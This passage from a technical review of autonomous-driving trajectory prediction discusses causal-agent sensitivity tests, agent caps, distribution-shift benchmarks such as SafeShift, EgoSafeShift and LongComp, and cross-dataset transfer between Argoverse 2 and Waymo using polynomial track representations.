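In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated the deletion tests on MTR and a related model, EDA, with five training runs each. Deleting the non-causal agents changed minADE by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, less than for any model in *CausalAgents*. Deleting the causal agents changed it by 62% and 73%. The newer models therefore distinguish causal from non-causal agents much more clearly, at least on average. However, they were trained on only a fifth of the Waymo data, so differences in setup may affect the comparison with the older results.

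The team also estimated each agent's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in a score when that agent joins the scene, taken over all orders in which the agents could be added. Suppose a model's error score is 10 with no other agents, 6 with only the car ahead, 11 with only a parked van, and 8 with both. Adding the car lowers the score by 4 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so its value is −3.5. Adding the van raises the score by 1 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so its value is +1.5. The two values sum to −2, the total effect of both agents.

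Jost and colleagues scored the models by the negative log-likelihood of the true path, which is lower when the model gives that path a higher probability. They then tested each model with only the agents that had lowered this score. The table shows the resulting minADE, which is comparable only within a row because the protocols differ between datasets.

| Model and dataset | No other agents (m) | All agents (m) | Helpful agents only (m) |
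|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.116 | 1.053 | 0.961 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.948 | 0.882 |
| BeTop, Waymo, joint prediction | 1.221 | 0.988 | 0.912 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.695 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.841 | 0.673 | 0.667 |

Including all agents lowered QEANet's error by 6%, while including only the helpful ones lowered it by 14%. Jost and colleagues conclude that many surrounding agents make predictions worse. Their results for MTR and EDA hardly support this, because removing the unhelpful agents improved minADE by less than 1%. To save computation, these results cover only scenes with at most 24 agents, so they don't show what happens in dense traffic.

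The last column also makes the models look better than they are, because choosing helpful agents requires knowing the true future. Such a choice would lower the error even if each agent shifted the prediction at random. When the team trained QEANet five times, the copies agreed on which agents helped only slightly more often than chance would predict, which suggests that much of the effect is random in this way. The effects were consistent within a single copy, so an irrelevant agent can have a stable effect on one trained model and the opposite effect on the next. A diagnosis based on one agent in one model is therefore weak evidence about the architecture.

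Researchers have since tried to make models respond to the right agents. Rahimi and colleagues added a training loss that ranks simulated agents by their true influence, which generally lowered errors on simulated scenes that were denser or had a new layout. Jost and colleagues added a layer that limits how much information about other agents gets through. It reduced MTR's sensitivity to non-causal agents from 12.7% to 11.6%, but did not help the model tell them from causal ones.

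### Missing agents and rare interactions

A cap on the number of agents causes a different error, because the network never receives the relevant agent. To look for this error, an experimenter can apply the model's cap to each scene labelled in *CausalAgents* and count the causal agents it excludes. If errors are higher in scenes that lose a causal agent than in equally crowded scenes that lose none, truncation is a likely cause. Causal agents tend to be close, so a cap that keeps the nearest agents should usually include them when the self-driving car is the target. The risk of excluding them is greater for other targets if the software measures distance from the self-driving car, because it may discard the target's neighbours.

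Raising the agent cap on a trained model is a less clean test, because it also gives the network more tokens than it trained with. Replacing the least relevant agent in the input with the excluded causal agent avoids this by keeping the number of tokens the same. If the prediction improves, the error came from leaving out the causal agent.

The effect of rare interactions is harder to isolate, because dense scenes have both more agents and more unusual manoeuvres. A simulation in *Leveraging Smooth Attention Prior for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2022) suggests how to separate the effect of rarity from that of extra agents. Two cars in neighbouring lanes swap places, and the one behind lets the other go first. Twenty more vehicles drive straight on in the outer lanes and affect neither car. In the common case, with 50 training examples, one particular car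 starts behind. In the rare case, the other car starts behind, and the training set has only 30% or 80% as many examples.

Both cases contain 22 vehicles and are mirror images, so a higher error in the rare case comes from the shortage of training examples. A further experiment could vary the number of irrelevant vehicles from 0 to 100 in both cases. If error rose equally in both, that would point to the extra agents as the cause. A rise only in the rare case would suggest that extra agents harm predictions only when the model has had few training examples of the manoeuvre.

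### A diagnostic sequence

The tests work best in order of effort, starting with those that need no retraining, and on several trained copies of the model rather than one. For each edit, the experimenter should record both the change in error and how far the predicted paths moved, because a prediction can change a lot without becoming more or less accurate.

1. Delete background agents from crowded scenes, first one at a time, then in small groups, then all together. Large shifts after single deletions indicate reliance on particular irrelevant agents. If only the complete deletion matters, the empty scene itself may be the cause.

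2. Add distant agents that cannot affect the target, such as parked cars copied from other scenes, in steps of perhaps 10, 50 and 150. Dilution should produce a gradual change that depends little on where the cars stand. Sudden jumps at certain positions suggest a learned shortcut. Another possibility is saturation, the opposite of dilution, in which attention collapses onto one token. *SSA* (2025) traces this to inputs of large magnitude, and distant agents have large coordinates in models with a single origin, such as SceneTransformer. The experimenter must check that the added cars get past the cap, or the test will show no effect for a trivial reason.

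3. Raise the cap, or swap excluded agents into the input. An improvement after a swap implicates truncation. If swapping helps but raising the cap doesn't, the benefit of the missing agent is probably being offset by the harm from the other new tokens.

4. Inspect attention. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights in the same head equals the difference between their scores, so the experimenter can read off $s$ and compare the measured weights with the formula. Weights alone are weak evidence, since, as Jost and colleagues point out, they often fail to match an input's real importance. A stronger test is to intervene. If the number of irrelevant agents has grown from 10 to 200, adding $\ln 20$ to the relevant agent's score restores its former weight. If the prediction then returns to what it was in the sparse scene, dilution caused the change.

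5. Compare a model trained with dense traffic and one trained without it on the same dense scenes, as described earlier, with the same cap for both. Truncation affects both models, so a large difference points to interactions or crowd sizes missing from training. The attention scores can help to tell these apart. If the model trained on dense traffic has a larger $s$, it has learned to counteract dilution. If $s$ is similar in both models but the errors differ, unfamiliar interactions are the more likely cause.

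## Testing on unseen road layouts and traffic situations

Experimenters can rank scenes by agent count, but no similar count measures how unfamiliar a road or traffic situation is. Before they re-split a dataset by scene context, they have to decide what makes two scenes alike. Researchers have compared scenes by the shape of their road network, by how dangerous they are, and by how the target agent's situation combines with the traffic around it. The held-out scenes differ depending on the definition, so a performance gap measured under one definition is weak evidence of the gap under another.

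### Early tests on unfamiliar roads

The simplest approach is to pick the unfamiliar roads by hand. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) does this with CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the driving simulator CARLA. It takes driving systems trained on recordings from one town and tests them on roundabouts, hills, turns that are not right angles and a busy town. These systems steer the car themselves, so the benchmark counts completed trips and infractions instead of measuring displacement errors.

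Two earlier systems had completed nearly every trip in a second, similar town, but on the roundabouts one completed 8% of its trips and the other, DIM, completed 20%. The hardest roads differed between systems. LbC-GT, which receives the exact state of the simulated scene, completed 65% of trips in the busy town but only 3% of trips with odd-angled turns, where DIM completed 74%.

Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, used recorded traffic from Argoverse 1. They described each recording by 21 features, such as how sharply the lane bends, and compressed these to two numbers. The k-means algorithm, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, then sorted the recordings into ten groups. They trained models on seven groups and tested them on the other three, which held 27%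 of the data. Prediction error (minFDE) was higher on the unseen groups than on the seen ones, by 5% for LaneGCN, 12% for WIMP and 15% for HiVT.

Ye and colleagues plotted the ten groups and took the lack of overlap as a sign that the split had worked. But k-means always divides the space into regions that don't overlap, even if the data are spread evenly. The plots therefore don't show that the groups are different kinds of road. The study also has no uniform split for comparison.

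When Stoler and colleagues applied the same clustering method to Waymo data in *SafeShift*, MTR's minFDE rose by only 3%, from 1.50 to 1.55 m, and its collision rate fell by 15%. The two studies also used different models and forecast lengths, but the method clearly doesn't guarantee a shift of a particular size.

### Turning a road network into numbers

The Environments benchmark in *ControlledShifts* compares roads by how they connect. Navarro and colleagues convert each scenario's map into a graph, a set of points joined by links, and describe the graph using the method from *NetLSD* (Tsitsulin, Mottin and colleagues, 2018).

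The method treats the graph as if it conducted heat. Imagine placing one unit of heat on a single point, letting it spread along the links for a time $t$, and noting how much remains where it started. Repeating this for every point and adding up the results gives the heat trace

$$h_t = \sum_j e^{-t\lambda_j}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are linked. The description of a graph is its heat trace at many different times.

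For example, a graph of four points in a chain, like a straight road, has eigenvalues 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. A graph of four points forming a junction, with one central point linked to the other three, has eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2.

| Time $t$ | Chain | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

At first the two are almost identical, because heat has reached only the nearest points. Later the chain has the higher value, because heat takes longer to travel from one end to the other. Small values of $t$ therefore describe local structure, and large values describe the whole network. If the roads form several unconnected pieces, the heat trace levels off at the number of pieces instead of 1. Tsitsulin and colleagues designed the description so that graphs of different sizes can be compared.

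In its basic form, the method uses only the links. It therefore represents a hairpin bend and a straight road with the same number of points as the same chain, unless the links are weighted by length or angle. Environments thus mainly tests predictors on unfamiliar connections between roads, whereas the features that Ye and colleagues used also include the shape of individual lanes.

Navarro and colleagues next group the maps by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every map on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They stop at ten clusters and give each a silhouette score. For one map, with average distance $a$ to the others in its cluster and $b$ to those in the nearest other cluster, the score is

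$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means the map closely resembles its own cluster and no other. The clusters with the highest scores form the test set.

This rule tends to withhold simple roads. Long corridors look alike, so they form a tight cluster, while complicated junctions differ from each other as well as from corridors. In the published examples, the withheld maps are long parallel roads with few crossings, and the training maps include wide junctions and parking areas. To test harder layouts, an experimenter could keep the same graph description and withhold the clusters with the most junctions.

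### Simpler roads, larger errors

The models had trained on more complicated roads than the ones they were tested on, yet all four transformers became less accurate.

| Model | minFDE, seen and unseen (m) | minFDE | minADE | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8.04 / 7.68 | −5% | 0% | +7% | −7% |
| AutoBot | 2.53 / 3.46 | +37% | +18% | +11% | −2% |
| SceneTransformer | 3.88 / 4.56 | +17% | +26% | +8% | −9% |
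| Wayformer | 2.72 / 2.93 | +8% | +10% | +10% | 0% |
| MTR | 3.24 / 3.49 | +8% | +10% | +8% | −8% |

A scene's complexity is therefore a poor measure of how unfamiliar it is to a predictor. These results are evidence against assuming that a predictor trained on city junctions can manage a straight road. The size of the effect is less certain, because each model was trained only once and AutoBot's results contain the oddities described earlier. Excluding AutoBot, minFDE rises by 8 to 17%.

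The naive model uses neither the map nor information about other agents, and its lower minFDE suggests that the car's own motion was no harder to predict. The most obvious explanation for the transformers' larger errors is therefore the unfamiliar map, though unfamiliar traffic on these roads could also be part of the cause.

The naive model's miss rate also rose, by 7%, even though its average error fell. This can happen if very large errors become rarer while moderate ones become more common. On a straight road, few cars turn off unexpectedly, so the worst errors disappear. But the withheld roads are also fast. For a car travelling at 30 m/s, a 3% error in estimated speed puts the predicted endpoint about 7 m off after eight seconds.

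Speed could also explain the transformers' results. The transformers already predict most turns, so speed errors probably make up a larger share of their total error than of the naive model's. Navarro and colleagues suggest that the withheld roads mainly test braking and accelerating. The naive model would then be a misleading control, because straight roads reduce its error more than they reduce the transformers'.

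Splitting each error into a part along the road and a part across it would help to decide whether speed or the map is the cause. Errors along the road would suggest speed, and paths that drift out of their lane would suggest the map. The experimenter could also train a transformer that receives other agents but no map. If its error didn't rise on the withheld roads, the map would be the likely cause.

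### Withholding dangerous situations

Unfamiliar situations can also arise on familiar roads. To the knowledge of Stoler and colleagues, *SafeShift* was the first attempt to re-split driving data by how dangerous the situations were. It scores danger using measurements of each agent, such as speed, acceleration and time spent waiting at a conflict point, and of each pair of agents, such as the time until they would collide.

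One pair measurement is the braking needed to avoid a crash, $\Delta v^2 / 2d$, where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed and $d$ is the gap. For example, a car closing at 10 m/s on another 20 m ahead needs to brake at 2.5 m/s². In the later *ScenarioCharacterization* comparison, Navarro and colleagues found that this value was zero for 60 to 80% of the pairs that included the self-driving car.

Recorded traffic contains few crashes, partly because drivers react in time. The score assumes that cars keep a constant speed, so it can identify near misses that don't appear in the recorded paths. However, under this assumption a car that stopped normally at a red light would have driven through it, so some of these near misses are just ordinary driving.

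The extra scoring changed the results only moderately. When the team scored only the recorded paths, MTR's collision rate rose from 0.041 on seen scenes to 0.088 on unseen ones. With the full score, it rose from 0.044 to 0.100.

The next table compares the full score with two other ways of splitting the same data. The collision rate is the number of other agents' recorded paths that each predicted path hits. The last column gives the same count for the path the agent actually took.

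| Split | MTR minFDE, seen and unseen (m) | MTR collision rate | Collision rate of recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.58 / 1.59 | 0.062 / 0.061 | 0.008 / 0.009 |
| Road and track clusters | 1.50 / 1.55 | 0.060 / 0.051 | 0.009 / 0.007 |
| Safety score | 1.59 / 1.59 | 0.044 / 0.100 | 0.005 / 0.017 |

On the dangerous scenes, MTR's collision rate more than doubled while its minFDE stayed the same. Measuring only distance errors would not have revealed this change. The recorded paths' collision rate rose by 0.012, compared with 0.056 for MTR, so they account for little of MTR's increase.

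A higher collision rate in dangerous scenes doesn't necessarily mean that the predictor generalised badly. The gaps between agents are smaller in these scenes, so equally accurate predictions will produce more collisions. An error of 1 m does no harm when the nearest car is 3 m away, but it causes a predicted collision when the gap is half a metre.

A rough calculation suggests that this explains most of the rise. Weighting MTR's two collision rates by the size of each part, as for minFDE, gives about 0.055 for the whole pool of scenarios, slightly below the 0.061 of the MTR trained on the uniform split. So leaving dangerous scenes out of training didn't raise the overall collision rate. A direct test would compare the two trained models on the withheld scenes alone.

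### EgoSafeShift and the role of density

Navarro and colleagues adapted the score for EgoSafeShift so that it measures danger to the self-driving car instead of danger anywhere in the scene. The table shows how the results change from seen to unseen scenarios.

| Model | minFDE | Miss rate | Collision rate, seen and unseen | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +3% | +7% | 0.049 / 0.053 | +8% |
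| AutoBot | +21% | +4% | 0.022 / 0.032 | +45% |
| SceneTransformer | +8% | 0% | 0.064 / 0.078 | +21% |
| Wayformer | +11% | +1% | 0.052 / 0.066 | +27% |
| MTR | +11% | −3% | 0.055 / 0.070 | +28% |

On EgoSafeShift, minFDE rose by 11% and the collision rate by 26%, averaged over all five models. Without the naive model, the average increases were 13% and 30%. The average collision rate did not rise on either of the other two shifted benchmarks.

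The miss rate rose by only 2% on average, much less than minFDE. A miss counts once however large the error is, which suggests that the models mostly made larger errors in cases they would have missed anyway. These are the cases that matter for a planner, and the miss rate alone would not show that the predictions had become worse.

The pooling calculation again gives little sign that training without dangerous scenes made collisions more frequent. Over the whole pool, the collision rates of Wayformer, SceneTransformer and MTR are either lower than under the uniform split or within about 5% of it. AutoBot's rate is about 40% higher, at 0.024 compared with 0.017, but still the lowest of any model.

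A danger score can also rise just because a scene has more agents. In *SafeShift*, an agent's score includes its pair scores with every other agent. Dividing the scene's total by the number of agents limits the effect of density but may not remove it. Suppose that every agent has an individual score of 5 and every pair a score of 1, ignoring the extra weight that the method gives to agents near a target. In a scene with 5 agents, the average score is 5 + 4 = 9. With 50 agents, it is 5 + 49 = 54, although no pair is in more danger.

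Real pair scores vary, and distant pairs add little, so the effect should be weaker in practice. The effect nearly disappears if the score uses only pairs that include the self-driving car, as Navarro and colleagues did in their *ScenarioCharacterization* comparison. In the same example, the scene score then rises only from 6.6 to 7.0. If EgoSafeShift also uses only these pairs, that would fit its 1% overlap with the scenes that have the most background agents.

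Traffic density can still affect a score that ignores the number of cars, because cars in dense traffic are closer together, which tends to raise the score. In that comparison, Waymo had more high-scoring scenes than Argoverse 2 or nuPlan, which Navarro and colleagues link to Waymo's denser vehicle traffic.

### New pairings and new contexts

Road clusters and danger scores each reduce a scene to one label or number. A left turn across oncoming traffic may be unfamiliar because the model has never trained on left turns, or because it has trained on them only when the road was clear. *LongComp* separates these cases by giving each target agent two labels.

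The ego context describes the agent's speed and acceleration, its position in the lane, the speed limit, and nearby stop signs, crossings and traffic lights. The social context describes the moving agents within 50 m, including the closest one ahead, behind, crossing from the left and so on, and how fast each is approaching.

These descriptions contain 346 numbers for the ego context and 1,443 for the social context. For each context, Stoler and colleagues train one small network to compress the description to 16 numbers and another to reconstruct the original. They then run k-means with $k = 11$ on each context's compressed descriptions. Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists have separate networks and clusters, and each type of agent has 121 possible pairings of an ego cluster with a social cluster.

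A 3 by 3 grid shows how the two test sets are formed. Suppose turning left is the ego context with the highest average Kalman difficulty, and crossing traffic is the hardest social context.

| Ego context | Clear road | Car ahead | Crossing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | training | training | open-world test only |
| Waiting at a light | training | training | both tests |
| Turning left | open-world test only | both tests | both tests |

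For the open-world split, the experimenter withholds the whole bottom row and right-hand column, so the model never trains on an agent that is turning left or facing crossing traffic. If the grid is larger, the experimenter also withholds the next hardest contexts until the test set is big enough.

The closed-world split starts the same way, but the experimenter returns half of each withheld context's pairings (here rounded down to one) to training. The model can then learn about left turns on a clear road and about crossing traffic while cruising. In the test, it must predict an agent turning left across traffic, a new pairing of two familiar contexts.

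Stoler and colleagues trained a small version of MTR, with 2.5 million parameters, on each split. The table gives its errors in metres on seen and unseen cases.

| Split | minADE | minFDE | Brier-FDE | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairings (closed world) | 2.11 / 2.11 | 4.63 / 4.99 | 5.12 / 5.47 | 5.0% |
| New contexts (open world) | 1.97 / 2.12 | 4.33 / 5.15 | 4.82 / 5.65 | 14.7% |

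Kalman difficulty rises by a similar amount on both test sets, about 20%, which supports the conclusion that wholly new contexts are harder for the model than new pairings. The raw errors make that conclusion less certain. On unseen cases, the two models have almost equal minADE, and their minFDE differs by only 3%. About two thirds of the difference between their minFDE gaps comes from the seen cases, where the open-world model's error was 0.30 m lower. That lower error is plausible because the open-world split removes the hardest contexts from the seen part entirely, while the closed-world split leaves half of their pairings there.

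If the open-world cases are easier throughout, a similar error on the open-world test set is still a worse result. But Stoler and colleagues report only how much harder each test set is than its own validation set, not how the two test sets compare in difficulty.

A cleaner comparison would test both models on the cases that neither trained on, which are the three cells marked "both tests" in the grid. The closed-world model has trained on each of those contexts in some other pairing, and the open-world model has not. If the training sets were the same size, the difference between the models' errors would show how much it helps to train on the parts of a situation separately.

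### Checking what a split measures

A developer who finds a gap usually wants to know which recordings to collect next, and some definitions make this easier than others.

| Definition | Can a person interpret the groups? | What determines the split | Is density mixed in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARNOVEL | Yes, each has a name | A person's choice | In the busy town |
| Environments | Roughly, by looking at example maps | The heat trace, number of clusters and silhouette rule | Indirectly, because road type affects traffic |
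| EgoSafeShift | The score yes, its cause only from the measurements behind it | The weights and limits on each measurement | Probably, through the distance between cars |
| LongComp | Partly, from examples of each cluster | The compression networks and number of clusters | Yes, as part of the social context |

Researchers can act directly on a result for roundabouts by recording more roundabouts. A high danger score is less specific, because a speeding car and a cyclist crossing the road could both produce it. The clusters in *LongComp* fall in between. Stoler and colleagues caption some of them with a shared behaviour, but a caption based on four examples may not fit the rest of the cluster.

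Silhouette scores, which give some idea of how distinct clusters are, range from 0.31 to 0.50 in *LongComp*. At 0.50, an agent is typically half as far from members of its own cluster as from those of the nearest other one. At 0.31 the ratio is about 0.7, so many agents must lie near a border, where a small change in the method could move them to another cluster. The scores may overstate how distinct the clusters are, because the compression networks were trained partly on a loss that pulls similar cases together.

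An experimenter can measure this dependence by repeating the clustering with another random start, a different number of clusters or a different description of the scene. If the new test set shares most of its scenarios with the old one, the split reflects something stable in the data. The overlap counts as agreement only if it is far above the 8% expected by chance.

*LongComp* needs a separate check for density, because the number of agents in the scene is one of the inputs to the social context. Busy scenes also have neighbours in more of the listed positions, which affects many of the other inputs. A "new" social context could therefore be little more than an unusually crowded one. The experimenter can compare how many agents are visible in the history in seen and unseen cases, then recalculate the gap using only cases with similar counts. If most of the gap disappears, the test was largely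 measuring density.

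## Testing on another city or dataset

A predictor used in a new city will encounter streets and traffic that are absent from its training data. Training on one dataset and testing on another comes closer to this situation than re-splitting a single dataset. But two datasets also differ in how their creators measured the traffic and processed the data, and any of these differences can raise the error.

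### What changes besides the streets

Tracking noise is the least visible difference between datasets. Yao estimated it by fitting smooth curves to recorded tracks and treating the remaining scatter as measurement error. For vehicles, the part of the noise that doesn't grow with distance has a standard deviation of 1.7 cm in Waymo, 4.4 cm in Argoverse 2 and 16.1 cm in Argoverse 1.

These values are small compared with prediction errors, but a predictor also needs speeds. If the errors in successive frames are independent, as Yao assumes, a speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart is off by about 0.24 m/s along each axis in Waymo and 0.62 m/s in Argoverse 2. A network trained on Waymo may therefore have learned to rely on small changes in speed that are mostly noise in Argoverse 2.

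A dataset's actual sampling rate can also differ from its stated rate. Argoverse 1 should contain ten positions a second, but 23% of its tracks deviate from that rate, and some tracks labelled as 5 seconds long last up to 25 seconds. Yao left the dataset out of the transfer tests because of its irregular timing and noise.

The same road can give a network different inputs because datasets use different map formats. Argoverse 2 describes a straight piece of lane by its two end points, while Waymo uses a row of closely spaced points. Waymo also tends to have longer and more curved lane segments, and it lacks lane boundaries inside junctions.

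The choice of target agents affects how hard the task is. Argoverse 2 has one target per scene, which is never the self-driving car and always stays in view. Waymo has up to eight, which may include the self-driving car, and favours agents that don't drive straight ahead at constant speed.

### Making two datasets comparable

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) designed a four-step protocol that sets a common task for the Argoverse 2 and Waymo datasets.

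1. Use the same length of history. The team chose the 5 seconds of Argoverse 2, so the moment of prediction in a Waymo scene moves from 1.1 to 5 seconds.
2. Score the same horizon. A 9.1-second Waymo scene has 4.1 seconds left after the longer history, so this is the limit for both datasets.
3. Keep only the map information that both datasets contain, which means lane centrelines and crossings.
4. Choose targets by one rule. Each scene has one target, which must stay in view and cannot be the self-driving car. In Waymo, the team took the first agent on the unordered target list that qualified.

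Both datasets are sampled ten times a second, so the protocol needs no resampling. It leaves 199,908 training and 24,988 validation scenes from Argoverse 2, and 472,235 training and 42,465 validation scenes from Waymo. The validation scenes serve as test sets because the future trajectories in the official test scenes are withheld.

Each step can change the task, so the team checked the effects. Removing map information hardly affected QCNet's accuracy on Argoverse 2. Forecast-MAE, the other published predictor in the study, never used that information, so removing it made no difference.

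The longer history had a larger effect. In 2025, Yao and colleagues measured how far Waymo's targets depart from constant velocity:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{R\,(\mathbf{p}_{\text{end}} - \mathbf{p}_{\text{start}})}{4.1\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_{\text{start}}$ and $\mathbf{p}_{\text{end}}$ are the positions at the start and end of the 4.1 seconds, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{start}}$ is the initial velocity, and $R$ rotates the scene so that the agent initially faces along the first axis. An agent that keeps its speed and direction has $\mathbf{d} = (1, 0)$. A car that starts at 10 m/s and ends 30 m ahead and 8 m to the left has $\mathbf{d} = (0.73, 0.20)$.

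The values were more widely spread when prediction started at 1.1 seconds, as in Waymo's own task, than at 5 seconds, as in the common task. Waymo had picked agents that would turn or brake, and the 5-second history often already includes the manoeuvre. This makes the common task easier than Waymo's own.

The protocol doesn't equalise tracking noise or the spacing of map points. A predictor that reads raw points still has to cope with both.

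### Tracks and roads as polynomials

Yao and colleagues built a predictor that replaces the points with smooth curves. Their model, Everything Polynomial or EP, describes each track and each piece of road by a Bernstein polynomial:

$$\mathbf{c}(\tau) = \sum_{n=0}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (1-\tau)^{N-n}\, \tau^n\, \mathbf{w}_n, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

For a track, $\tau$ is the fraction of the time span that has elapsed. The control points $\mathbf{w}_0, \dots, \mathbf{w}_N$ are positions that determine the curve. The curve starts at the first control point and ends at the last, but usually only passes near the others.

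A 5-second history has 50 recorded positions, or 100 numbers. With $N = 5$, six control points replace them with 12 numbers. Suppose the fit to a car's track gives the control points (0, 0), (10, 0), (20, 0), (30, 0), (38, 2) and (44, 6), in metres. The formula then gives these positions:

| Time (s) | Forward (m) | Left (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
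| 4 | 37.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 44.0 | 6.0 |

The car starts at 10 m/s, slows down and begins to turn left. Its final velocity is $N(\mathbf{w}_5 - \mathbf{w}_4)$ divided by the 5 seconds, which is (6, 4) m/s. Unlike a list of 50 points, this curve cannot jump 30 cm to the side and back within two frames, so the network has less opportunity to learn one dataset's measurement errors.

The curves lose little real motion. For 5-second vehicle tracks, Yao found that the curves missed the recorded positions by an average of 5.1 cm along the direction of travel and 1.6 cm across it in Argoverse 2, and by 2.2 cm and 0.8 cm in Waymo. Part of this error is noise in the recordings, which the curves should not reproduce. By comparison, the best predictors' average errors over 4.1 seconds are at least 35 cm.

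The software represents roads with $N = 3$ and splits Waymo's longer lane segments in half until the average fitting error is below 10 cm. Four control points can therefore describe any piece of lane, however many points the dataset used. Frenet coordinates, which measure positions relative to a lane, can also make scenes from different datasets look alike.

EP predicts a position, a velocity and an acceleration at both 3 and 6 seconds. Together with the current position, these give seven conditions, exactly enough to determine the seven control points of a curve with $N = 6$.

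Some of EP's robustness may come from an adjustment that its competitors lack. The filter that fits each history uses noise levels and typical motions that Yao estimated separately for each dataset, so when EP is tested on Waymo, its input has already been adjusted to Waymo's tracking.

### From Argoverse 2 to Waymo

The 2024 study also compared ways of learning from agents other than the target. Forecast-MAE describes the whole scene from the target's position and predicts six paths for the target but only one for every other agent. The team calls this heterogeneous augmentation and uses it in EP-F. EP-Q follows QCNet, which describes the scene from each agent's own position and predicts six paths for every agent, with equal weight in training. The team calls this homogeneous augmentation. For comparison, the team trained versions that learned from targets only.

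All models trained on Argoverse 2. Each pair of errors gives minFDE on Argoverse 2 and then on Waymo.

| Model | Parameters | One path (m) | Rise | Six paths (m) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 2.301 / 3.368 | 46% | 0.701 / 1.016 | 45% |
| QCNet, targets only | | 2.519 / 4.321 | 72% | 0.772 / 1.376 | 78% |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 2.459 / 4.336 | 76% | 0.792 / 1.537 | 94% |
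| Forecast-MAE, targets only | | 2.787 / 4.374 | 57% | 0.874 / 1.562 | 79% |
| EP-Q | 0.33 million | 2.830 / 2.938 | 4% | 0.922 / 1.150 | 25% |
| EP-F | 0.35 million | 2.555 / 3.453 | 35% | 0.865 / 1.379 | 59% |
| EP, targets only | | 2.617 / 3.563 | 36% | 0.880 / 1.409 | 60% |

The ranking on Argoverse 2 was a poor guide to the ranking on Waymo. EP-Q had the highest single-path error of the seven models on Argoverse 2 and the lowest on Waymo. But when the models predicted six paths, QCNet was the most accurate on both datasets. EP-Q's small percentage rise in error therefore does not make it the better choice for a planner that uses several paths.

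Learning from all agents in the same way reduced QCNet's single-path error on Waymo from 4.321 to 3.368 m, a larger improvement than on Argoverse 2. Forecast-MAE's approach lowered its error on Argoverse 2 but hardly changed it on Waymo, so the gap between the two datasets widened. EP-Q also improved on the targets-only version of EP, but the two differ in coordinate system as well as training targets.

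EP is much smaller than the published models, and a small network may generalise better just because it has less capacity to memorise. To test this, Yao and colleagues shrank Forecast-MAE to 313,000 parameters and QCNet to 413,000. EP still lost less accuracy on Waymo than either, and it now had lower six-path errors there than the shrunken QCNet, so size alone doesn't explain its robustness. EP-F also ran faster than QCNet, taking 4.7 milliseconds instead of 121 for a scene with 50 agents on one graphics processor.

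Adding mirror images of the training scenes, a common technique that turns left turns into right turns, lowered EP-F's single-path minFDE from 2.56 to 2.50 m on Argoverse 2 but raised it from 3.45 to 3.53 m on Waymo. The differences are small, and the published results don't include the spread over repeated runs.

### Reversing the direction

In 2025, Yao and colleagues trained the models on Waymo and tested them on Argoverse 2. Every model did much worse on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo, although the researchers had expected better generalisation because Waymo supplied more than twice as many training scenes. EP-Q's single-path minADE rose by 78%, whereas it had fallen by 2% when the model was trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo. EP-Q still had the lowest error on Argoverse 2.

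To save memory, the team had limited QCNet to 80 map elements per scene. For his 2026 thesis, Yao raised the limit to 150. QCNet's six-path minADE still rose by 95% on Argoverse 2, compared with 102% under the lower limit, so that limit had caused little of the increase.

The rise in error from one dataset to the other reflects both the unfamiliar data and the difficulty of the test scenes. The thesis reports scores on each test set for models trained on either dataset, so the two effects can be separated. Each pair in this table gives six-path minFDE on the same scenes, first after training on the test set's own dataset, then after training on the other.

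| Model | Tested on Waymo (m) | Rise | Tested on Argoverse 2 (m) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.700 / 1.016 | 45% | 0.701 / 1.210 | 73% |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.829 / 1.537 | 85% | 0.792 / 1.369 | 73% |
| EP-Q | 0.802 / 1.150 | 43% | 0.922 / 1.196 | 30% |
| EP-F | 0.821 / 1.379 | 68% | 0.865 / 1.329 | 54% |

On this comparison, only QCNet transfers worse from Waymo to Argoverse 2. The other three models lose more accuracy from Argoverse 2 to Waymo. EP-Q's change from −2% to +78% also shrinks when the test scenes are the same, with training on the other dataset raising its single-path minADE by 39% on Waymo and 26% on Argoverse 2. Most of the apparent reversal occurs because the Argoverse 2 scenes are harder for EP-Q, even when it has trained on that dataset.

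The comparison has a flaw of its own. The models trained on Argoverse 2 learned to predict 6 seconds, while those trained on Waymo learned to predict only the 4.1 seconds that count in the test. This probably gives the Waymo-trained models an advantage on both test sets. Combining the two directions cancels it, provided that it multiplies a model's error by the same factor on both:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{e_{A \to W}\; e_{W \to A}}{e_{A \to A}\; e_{W \to W}}}$$

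where $e_{A \to W}$ is the error after training on Argoverse 2 and testing on Waymo, and so on. Differences in difficulty between the test sets cancel in the same way. The result is an average cost of transfer, which is 36% for EP-Q, 58% for QCNet, 61% for EP-F and 79% for Forecast-MAE.

EP therefore transfers better than the published model that shares its training approach, by about 20 percentage points in each case. The polynomials may not account for all of this difference, because EP also differs in size and architecture and uses the adjusted noise settings. The combined figure also does not show which direction of transfer is harder.

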